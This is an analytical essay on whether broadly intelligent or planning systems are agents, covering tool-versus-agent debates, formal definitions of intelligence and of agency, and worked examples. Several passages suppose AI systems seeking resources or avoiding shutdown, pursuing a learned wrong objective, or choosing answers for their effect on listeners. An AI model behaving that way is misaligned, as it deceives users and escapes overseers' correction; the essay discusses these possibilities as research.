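# Agency, Broad Intelligence and Planning: Whether a System That Can Answer Any Planning Question Is an Agent

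## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their consequences and keeps adjusting them toward some outcome. Some researchers and philosophers hold that a machine able to solve varied problems across a wide domain, including new ones, is already an agent. Others hold that pursuing goals is a further property, which a very intelligent machine might lack. Planning is central to the disagreement because a system that correctly answers "which action would best achieve X?" seems to do most of what an agent does.

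When a traveller types "airport" into a route planner, the program displays the best way to get there. A self-driving car runs the same route calculation and then drives the traveller to the airport. What does the car have that the planner lacks?

### What the car adds

The calculation they share is an old and well-understood one. The program stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points, roads are links between them, and each road has a cost such as the minutes it takes. A standard method called A* search builds routes outward from the start, always extending the partial route for which

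$$g(n) + h(n)$$

is lowest. Here $g(n)$ is the cost of getting as far as junction $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from there to the airport. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the cheapest route. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, call this a static problem, since the calculation takes no account of how other road users react from moment to moment.

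A car that had only the route would not get out of the parking space. Hu and colleagues describe two more layers of planning above the pedals. Behaviour planning picks manoeuvres: follow, change lane, yield. Trajectory planning then works out the short stretch of motion just ahead, by choosing the controls $a_t$ that minimise

$$E(s_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

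In this formula, $s_t$ is the state of the car at step $t$, $C_t$ is the cost of that step, $T$ is the number of steps ahead that are calculated, $E$ is the cost of the car's final state, and $f$ predicts the next state from the present state and the controls. Further constraints keep the car within its physical limits and prevent collisions. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes a lower-level control system that constantly compares the actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones and corrects the difference.

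So driving there takes more than one extra step after the route calculation. Much of what the car adds is further, more detailed planning, which it repeats as the road changes. The rest is sensors, a connection to the wheels and brakes, and a destination that stays set after the first calculation. Suppose the ring road closes ten minutes into the trip. The displayed route was correct but is now useless, and it stays on the screen until the traveller asks again. The car detects the closure and calculates another route because its destination is still set to the airport.

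With the planner, the traveller supplies the missing parts by watching the road, turning the wheel and asking again after a wrong turn. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online comment from the dispute described below, illustrates the contrast with two requests, "Take me to my house" and "What's the quickest route to get to my house?" The traveller can also stop. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, counts this as a real difference between the two kinds of system, because people who carry out a plan step by step can abandon it once the steps start to look wrong.

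### Plans, policies, models and scaffolds

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) defines planning as the ability to take a goal and generate a "recipe" that will achieve it if someone follows the recipe under favourable conditions. The goal is the outcome the recipe should bring about, here arrival at the airport. Execution means following the recipe, often under unfavourable conditions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a correct plan can still fail when a machine translates it into the wrong movements. A machine in the physical world also has to keep moving while it computes what to do next.

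To plan, a system needs a world model, which is a way of predicting what follows from a state and an action. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) divides the thinking part of a conventional agent into a world model and a planner that uses that model to work out how to reach goals. The route planner's world model is the graph with its travel times, and the car's also includes the function $f$.

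A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A route that lists turns in order is useless after one wrong turn, but a policy still gives the next action. A system can follow a policy without planning while it acts. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) notes that an actor does not, strictly speaking, need a plan, and describes a reactive actor that chooses among applicable methods by a fixed order of preference.

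Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a program that engineers train on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. If a traveller asks one for the way to the airport, it gives written directions and does nothing further. Used this way, it is a question-answering model and is comparable to the route planner, although nobody can read off its method as they can with A*.

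To build something like the car from a model, programmers write a scaffold, a surrounding program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes, runs the actions it chooses and returns the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model plans and reasons, while the software around it turns its outputs into actions and the outcomes into new inputs. The report does not count a system without such a loop as an AI agent. It calls the software that does this translating a "harness" and reserves "scaffold" for the software that supplies tools, though many writers use one word for both.

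*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the policy to the model and scaffold together, because the model's parameters and the scaffold's prompts, memory, tools and control logic jointly determine each action. On that account, the model is only one part of the system that acts, so asking whether the model alone is an agent may be the wrong question. Running the model in a loop does not fully settle whether the whole system is an agent, either. *AI Agent Scaffolds*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this dispute took place, observes that scaffolded systems do not obviously have goals of their own.

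### Three claims that come apart

The identity claim is that agency and broad intelligence are the same thing. The planning claim is that answering planning questions is planning. The sufficiency claim is that competence in a domain is enough for goal-directed action in it. These claims are separate, though people who believe one tend to end up assuming the others.

Suppose someone has already worked out the correct turn toward the airport from every junction in the city and stored the results in a table. Two more machines can then use the table without doing any search. A kiosk displays the entry for the junction where it stands. A shuttle reads the table at every junction and steers accordingly, so it reaches the airport even after a wrong turn.

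| Machine | Identity claim | Planning claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner (searches, displays) | fits | fits | counterexample |
| Car (searches, drives) | counterexample | fits | fits |
| Kiosk (looks up, displays) | fits | counterexample | counterexample |
| Shuttle (looks up, drives) | counterexample | counterexample | fits |

The route planner plans in order to answer, but it never acts on its answers, however good they are. The car acts on its competence and is an agent, but it can only drive, so agency cannot require breadth. The kiosk answers correctly without planning. It is neither broad nor an agent, so it is consistent with the identity claim. The shuttle also answers without planning, if someone reads its table, but it acts on its competence. For any two of the claims, the report's table includes a machine that fits one and is a counterexample to the other.

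These verdicts are open to dispute. A defender of the planning claim may reply that planning took place when someone compiled the table. A defender of the identity claim may deny that a car is an agent in any interesting sense, and some rival definitions of "agent" would allow this. The defender could instead give up half the claim. "Agency is broad intelligence" implies both that every agent is broadly intelligent and that every broadly intelligent system is an agent, and the car is evidence against only the first. The second is the half with consequences, and none of the four machines tests it, because all four are narrow. Testing it would take a broad adviser, a system that answers planning questions about medicine, engineering or war as well as the route planner answers them about roads, and that does nothing else.

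### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2012

The modern dispute began over whether it was sensible to build such an adviser. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) reviewed the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He complained that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, and pointed out that Google Maps was not one.

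In Karnofsky's definitions, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the other high-scoring options, while the agent executes A. Because the tool's instructions don't tell it to maximise P, he called it a category error to say that the tool wants something, and he saw no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive. Programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so he pictured future AI as a tool by default, and he considered a tool much safer than an agent.

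In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute, arguing that a planner and an agent would be much alike internally. Karnofsky had sketched a planner that scores every possible action and reports the best. No program can check every action, and the sketch left four components unexplained: the understanding of what the user wants, the world model, the selective search and the explanation to the user. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could explain a recommended move only with a tree of billions of move sequences. A useful planner must therefore choose what to tell people, and may have to do so by predicting the effect on them. Yudkowsky also denied that software mostly advises people, noting that trading programs place orders without human approval.

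In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a fixed display routine with no scoring function behind it. Yudkowsky thought this would at least be hard to build for a superhuman planner. A line on a map is enough to explain a route, but a plan for curing a disease would need much more explanation. This is the most useful part of the exchange because it identifies where reporting a plan could become a kind of acting, though it does not show that planning amounts to agency.

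Karnofsky later moved partway toward the opposing view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, might make agents easier to build than tools, though he still saw some potential in tools.

### Why the answer matters

The answer determines whether people should expect a very capable adviser to behave as an agent does. An agent with a goal may have reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off, since both can help with almost any goal. If broad intelligence is agency, or if competence is enough for goal-directed action, then a good enough adviser comes with such behaviour, and restricting it to answers at best contains an agent. If both claims are false, its builders decide whether to add what the car adds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take something like the latter view in *How Could AI Eliminate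 Humanity?* They treat capability, autonomy and access to the outside world as separate factors in the risk, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power.

The distinction matters for safety because a danger that comes from the system's own pursuit of something calls for different precautions than one that comes from the people who use its plans. Some people think the distinction matters little. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a discussion of how the 2012 forecasts had fared, argued that a system better than humans at making plans that change the world is dangerous with or without the means to act. That may be right about the size of the danger.

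The question also matters in practice, because testers often judge a language model by asking it what it would do in some situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that such answers show how an agent built on the model will behave. The assumption holds only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. The paper gives reasons and some experimental evidence against the assumption, but calls both preliminary and leaves it as an open empirical question.

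## What broad intelligence means, and whether it includes pursuing goals

Whether every broadly intelligent system is an agent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Some researchers define intelligence as success at reaching goals, so by their definitions a system that pursues nothing cannot be very intelligent. Others define it as efficient learning or a wide range of abilities, and a system could have either without pursuing anything. The choice of definition can therefore settle the question before anyone has examined a machine.

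An imaginary machine called a perfect predictor helps to compare the definitions. It answers every question correctly, including questions about which action would best achieve some aim, and gives the right odds when the outcome depends on chance. It never carries out anything it describes, and it does nothing between questions. It is an extreme version of the broad adviser in the 2012 dispute, and nobody could build it.

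### Definitions that include pursuing goals

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed how psychologists and AI researchers use the word "intelligence", settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula. In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. They chose rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands language, just as animal trainers use food because they cannot explain the goal to a rat.

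The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment $\mu$ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the simplest environments count the most.

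A toy version with two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples, shows how the sum works. In the coin game, the player guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads and earns 1 for a correct guess. The best guess is one head, which is right half the time. In the slide game, resting at the bottom of a playground slide in round $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the player slides down and earns $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is now the number of that round. Resting for ever brings in 1/16 altogether, while climbing and sliding by turns brings in 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which comes to 1/3. Suppose that the shortest programs take 3 bits for the coin game and 5 for the slide, giving weights of 1/8 and 1/32. (These lengths are invented, since no program can compute $K$ in general.)

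| Agent | Coin game | Slide game | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses one head, climbs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.0729 |
| Guesses one head, always rests | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.0645 |
| Guesses no heads, climbs | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.0417 |

The second agent looks only at the next reward, so it never climbs. It still beats the third, which plans ahead but guesses badly in the simpler game. If the two program lengths are swapped, the third agent beats the second, 0.0495 to 0.0234. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can shift when the programming language changes, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a basis for the weights. That dispute doesn't affect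 the identity claim, because under any weights an agent scores only through the reward its actions bring in.

Under this definition, a very intelligent system pursues reward successfully, so the half of the identity claim that matters for safety, that broadly intelligent systems pursue goals, is true by definition. The other half, that any system pursuing goals is broadly intelligent, is still false, as it was for the self-driving car. Deep Blue plays to win, but Legg and Hutter give it a very low score because it can do nothing except play chess.

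The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to use the word similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. But a system can have this skill without using it. Xin Guan's philosophy thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, defines the instrumentally rational agent as one that acts in ways that are good for its ends, which requires both ends and actions. Bostrom's phrase can refer either to having the skill or to acting on one's ends, and intelligence involves pursuing goals only in the second sense.

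In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In their example, a driver going to the airport predicts when anticipating that a light will turn yellow, and steers when finding the turns that end at the terminal. The division helpfully separates two abilities that the word "intelligence" combines. But defining steering as "finding" actions leaves a gap, since an ordinary route planner also finds the turns.

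Several people have argued that intelligence and instrumental rationality are different. One argument, from an online forum discussion of Bostrom's definition, is based on weakness of will. Someone may know that it would be sensible to start their tax return tonight, but watch television instead. They are being instrumentally irrational but may still be highly intelligent, so intelligence seems necessary but not sufficient for reaching one's goals. (Some patients with brain damage are a more extreme example, because their test scores are unaffected but their practical lives go badly wrong.) In the forum argument, intelligence is epistemic rationality, which means forming accurate beliefs from experience, and a system could do this by observation alone.

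The weak-willed person is a good example of how someone can be intelligent and still often fail to achieve their goals. It does not show that intelligence can exist without pursuing goals, because a weak-willed person still pursues some. Bostrom could also reply that the person has the skill but fails to use it. Participants in the forum discussion pointed out a further complication, that a system with limited computing power has to choose what to think about, which is a kind of action. The person who proposed the epistemic definition accepted this but did not count the choice as part of intelligence. A real machine would then need some instrumental rationality to have much intelligence, even under a definition meant to separate the two.

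Guan also objects with cases of success that take no intelligence. A pupil gets the right answer by blindly following a taught procedure, and a homeowner grows rich because prices rise in the neighbourhood. Legg and Hutter can explain away the homeowner's success, because luck in one environment counts for little in a sum over all of them. They are less able to explain away the pupil's, because they accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it worked across enough environments, and they say they do not care what happens inside. Guan's own alternative ties intelligence to a network of motivations and the ability to adapt, so rejecting instrumental rationality does not by itself remove goals from the concept of intelligence.

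### Definitions that leave goals out

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone does not count, because developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His formula, slightly simplified, is

$$\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right].$$

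The average runs over the tasks $T$ in a chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on solving it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. Chollet measures the three quantities in the fraction against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that does best on the training examples.

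Goals barely appear in Chollet's framework. He assumes that the system tries to produce skilled programs and says that he does not attempt to model why it should. His formula is the same whether the system's "response" is a completed puzzle or a robot's movement. He also says that he is not trying to give the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, similarly argues that efficient learning is certainly a manifestation of intelligence, but that the loose everyday notion probably does not reduce to it.

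His tests have moved toward action all the same. The puzzles that accompanied the 2019 paper show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker works out the rule and fills in one more grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced them with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Chollet co-founded the organisation and designed the benchmark. A player must explore, form a model of how the game works, discover what counts as winning and then get there. The score for each level is

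$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the number a strong human player needed. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Private reasoning costs nothing, because only moves count. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but every model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, so the games test the pursuit of a goal that someone else has supplied. Acting successfully does not always take intelligence, either. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that each of the 25 public games can be beaten by some unintelligent strategy, ten of them by a single blind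 step. The foundation treats those games as a demonstration, though, and bases official scores on harder, private ones.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) base their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the testing of humans. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a standard psychological theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI.

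A system can pass nearly every test in this battery by giving an answer. Planning is worth 1%, and a system earns it by writing correct plans, such as an itinerary through three European cities that fits the available flights and a friend's dates. It does not have to carry them out. Adaptation is worth another 1%. Testers measure it with a card-sorting task, in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", then drop it when the rule changes without warning. Unlike writing a plan, this task involves a series of moves with feedback. A further 1% is for speed and accuracy with a mouse pointer, as in drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Of the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation, and GPT-4 earned neither. A system could reach 98% without being able to plan or adapt.

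The identity claim is false under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which they plainly did not intend as a measure of independent action. They separately define "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without human help. They say such systems might arrive before or after AGI.

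### Scoring the perfect predictor

The definitions disagree widely about the machine that answers everything and does nothing.

| Definition | What earns credit | Verdict on the perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward that actions bring in | Anything from very low to very high, depending on whether its answers count as actions |
| Bostrom | Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Supremely intelligent, if an unused skill counts |
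| Yudkowsky and Soares | Predicting and steering | Perfect at predicting; steering depends on whether finding an action is enough |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Close to zero |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Performance across ten abilities | Almost full marks |

Chollet's verdict may be the surprising one, because his formula gives the predictor a very low score. Suppose the shortest program that solves some task is 1,000 bits long, and the predictor already contains all but 10 of them. Its priors are then 0.99 and the generalisation difficulty is at most 0.01, so the fraction in the formula comes to about 0.01. A learner that starts with 100 of the bits, gains 400 from training and still faces a gap of 500 gets a fraction of 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1, which is about a hundred times higher. Chollet would not count a finished, unchanging predictor as the kind of thing that can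 be intelligent, because he assigns intelligence to the process that produces skill. Training a neural network is such a process, and he calls the resulting network a "skill program". The predictor's low score therefore has nothing to do with its failure to act, and a robot that could already do everything when it left the factory would score just as badly.

On the ability battery, the predictor loses a point for being unable to use a mouse pointer and little else, provided that it can answer in pictures and sound as well as text. Read strictly, this means that a machine able to answer any question in science falls short of AGI because it cannot draw circles with a mouse, which is a weak reason to exclude it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, raises a more serious doubt. It finds that the battery's structure excludes autonomous agency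 but leaves open whether performing when prompted is meant to be enough. If it is not, a machine that does nothing until asked may not qualify as AGI.

Legg and Hutter's agents have to produce an action on every turn, so someone must decide which actions the predictor's answers and silences count as. In the toy case, the same predictor gets a different score depending on that decision. If nobody enters its guesses in the coin game and its silence at the slide counts as resting, it scores 1/32 × 1/16, or about 0.002. If its answers count as guesses in the coin game but nobody acts on its advice at the slide, it scores 0.0645, the same as the short-sighted agent, although it would correctly answer that climbing is worthwhile. If someone also connects its advice to the climbing, it scores 0.0729, the same as the best agent in the table.

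Something similar happens with real models, whose scores can depend almost entirely on how they are connected to a game. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one of its public games, the model scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% inside a hand-built harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without a harness.

A defender of the identity claim can object that the predictor does act, because giving an answer is an action and a correct answer can earn reward. Legg and Hutter's coin game supports this, since the player's only action in it is a guess. On this view, every intelligent system acts, and the perfect predictor is an agent whose goal is to be right.

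The objection is correct about the formalism, but it does not establish the identity claim. Guessing how the coins will land does not affect them. Legg and Hutter distinguish passive environments, such as number sequences to be continued, from active ones, in which the agent's actions affect what happens next. They criticise intelligence tests that use only passive environments, because success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". The perfect predictor is a spectator in this sense. It gives an answer because the answer is correct, whereas an agent of the kind that worries people would choose its answer for the effects of giving it. (Yudkowsky's point about explanations chosen for their effect on the listener describes how such a predictor might gradually become such an agent.) If being right is enough of a goal to make something an agent, then the route planner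 is an agent too, and the identity claim is true but implies nothing about behaviour.

The same difficulty affects Legg and Hutter's reason for including goals. They allow that a system with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Yet people could observe the perfect predictor's intelligence by asking it questions, and its answers would have enormous consequences. Legg and Hutter could reply that giving those answers is acting in pursuit of a goal, but they would then have to accept the thin sense of "goal" in which the route planner also has one.

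### What a definition cannot settle

Suppose two laboratories test the same trained model, one with the ability battery and the other with Legg and Hutter's formula. The first might call the model generally intelligent, and the second might not, because the model gets little done when left to act. The laboratories could still agree about every fact of its behaviour, and neither verdict would change what it does when run.

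Both definitions leave something uncertain. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, highly intelligent systems by definition pursue reward, but a model's brilliant answers don't show whether it is highly intelligent. Under the battery's definition, brilliant answers are very good evidence of intelligence, but being intelligent implies nothing about what the system pursues. An argument changes the meaning of "intelligent" partway through if it uses the battery to establish that a model is intelligent and then uses Legg and Hutter's definition to infer that the model must have goals.

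The remaining question is whether a system trained to answer well across a wide domain also comes to choose actions for their consequences. To answer it, researchers need a test for agency that does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

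## What makes a system an agent

Researchers have no agreed test for agency. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading AI companies define the word differently. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model to direct its own steps and tool use. A program that books flights by calling a model at three points the programmer fixed in advance may be an agent by OpenAI's definition, but not by Anthropic's. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't ask how that would be possible.

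The older definitions differ on whether being an agent depends on how best to predict a system, what it computes internally, or what it would do if the world worked differently. Most of them don't include the breadth of a system's abilities, so they might separate agency from intelligence.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance starts from its material and the forces on it. The design stance starts from what its designers built it to do. The intentional stance starts from the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. Someone playing against a strong chess program can predict its moves much better by expecting it to win a rook when it can than by tracing currents through the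 chip. The design stance is enough to predict what a calculator will do.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the wider view behind this, called interpretationism. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that this requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, so very simple creatures can qualify. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, adopt a similar reading when they treat agency as acting as if trying to push the world in some direction. (Nate Soares's "wanting in the behaviourist sense" belongs to the same family.)

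Economists and AI researchers often make the idea more precise by saying that an agent maximises expected utility. The agent gives every outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

A driver's choice of road can be evidence about the driver's goal. Suppose the motorway to the airport takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, while the back road always takes 30. A driver who wants the shortest average trip takes the motorway, which averages 28 minutes. A driver who only needs to arrive within 35 minutes takes the back road, because the motorway is too slow one time in five.

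Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one is not enough to make a system an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a function that assigns 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a bottle cap maximises such a function. A function that assigns 0 to every outcome also works, because every action then maximises it.

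The best reply is that such functions predict nothing, because one must already know everything the bottle cap does before writing down its utility function. The objective "get there in as few minutes as possible", by contrast, is much shorter than a list of a driver's past turns, and it also predicts the driver's turns in a city where nobody has watched them drive. One formal proposal, by Laurent Orseau and others, therefore counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of an objective.

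Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find two faults in this proposal. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks as though it were minimising the flow of water.

### Looking for a search inside

Hubinger and colleagues look instead at what happens inside a system. They define an optimiser, a narrower notion than an agent, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective stored explicitly within it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what something is for from what it is itself aiming at, if anything.

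They illustrate the difference with a program that learns to find its way through mazes. Its trainers reward it for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. If training produces an internal search, the stored objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and the program would behave the same way in training with either one. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, a program with the door objective goes to a door, while one with the red objective goes to the furniture.

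This account excludes rocks and bottle caps, but it includes systems that never act, such as the route planner, because it counts all planning algorithms as optimisers. It also requires an objective to be "explicitly represented", which is hard to apply to a human brain, let alone a neural network with billions of parameters. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

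Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines "agentic planning" as making plans with the help of a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives, and then executing them. The objectives need not be explicit, and the system need not literally contain a list of scored options. It must be similar enough to a system that chooses actions for their predicted results that we can forecast its behaviour in the same way. He counts the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, and probably some self-driving cars, as agentic planners, but not thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling downhill or robots that twitch at random.

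Under Carlsmith's definition, a system that merely generates plans does not qualify as an agent. His example is a language model that is given the opening words of an excellent business plan and continues the text. But a system that can only answer questions can qualify if it selects its answers to promote its objectives. Suppose two models produce the same business plan word for word, one because those words were a likely continuation and the other because an investor who read them would hand over money. Only the second is an agent in Carlsmith's sense, and he concedes that the outputs may not reveal which model is which.

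Other writers no longer look for a single line between agents and other systems. Kenton and colleagues' list of rival definitions includes one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed six traits, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What it involves | A system with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A detailed physics model that leaves out its own outputs |
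| Planning | Considering many courses of action, including long ones | A program that looks only at the next step |
| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps promises whatever happens |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects far away and far in the future | A chess program, for which nothing exists beyond the board |
| Coherence | Unity behind the plan it judges best | A committee whose members undermine each other |
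| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | A script that runs its steps in a fixed order |

A calculator has essentially none of these traits. A route planner is slightly consequentialist, since it prefers faster routes. A question-answering model could know an enormous amount about the world and still lack planning or consequentialism. Kenton and colleagues reply that Ngo means a much stronger kind of agency than they need, and that each trait is open to interpretation. Their reply is fair, but a profile gives more information than a yes or no. Philosophers have since proposed similar profiles. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its goal-directedness, its autonomy, its direct effect on its surroundings, its long-term planning and its ability to act for reasons.

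### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently, provided it could learn of the difference. The definition generalises an intuition about examples such as a firm that sets prices to maximise profit. The firm would change its prices if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

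In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

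and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the set-up and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials.

| Change | Chance of cheese going right | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | 0.30 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the step ($p = 0.25$) | 0.30 | Left |
| Both | 0.70 | Right |

A mouse that switches direction after either change alone, but turns right when both apply, is choosing its direction to get the cheese. If it simply liked turning right, it would go right in every row.

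A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the cheese arrives wherever the mouse goes, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats. A cheese-seeking mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to what actions do but the finished policy generally does not. A champion game-playing system could therefore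 stop being an agent when its training ends. This may seem odd, but they regard it as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

An experimenter can often use the prompt to tell a language model about the change instead of retraining the model. Suppose a traveller always turns the opposite way from the directions and tells the model so. A system that chooses its words to get the traveller to the airport will swap "left" and "right", while one that reports the correct route will not. Whether a chat model swaps them may depend on whether the traveller asks for the route or for help getting there.

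### A bacterium and six machines

The most useful disagreements between the accounts are about very simple creatures. A gut bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It can't steer toward food, but it compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Suppose, to simplify, that it can only swim toward the food or away from it, that runs in each direction are equally common, and that runs toward the food last 2 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1. In every 3 seconds of swimming, it gains an average of 1 second's worth of distance, so it drifts toward the food at a third of its swimming speed. If someone moves the food to the other side of the bacterium, the drift changes direction.

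This looks like goal pursuit with hardly any intelligence. The table compares the bacterium with six machines. Only some of the verdicts appear in the works themselves, and the rest come from applying the works' definitions.

| System | Dennett: do goals help predict it? | Hubinger and colleagues: does it search under an explicit objective? | Carlsmith: does it plan agentically? | Kenton and colleagues: would it change its policy? |
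|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | Only with its designers |
| Bacterium | Somewhat | No | No | Only with its evolution |
| Calculator | No | No | No | Only with its designers |
| Route planner | Yes, for the route | Yes | No | For changed roads, but not for changed travellers |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, if it searches moves | Yes | Only if someone updates its rules |
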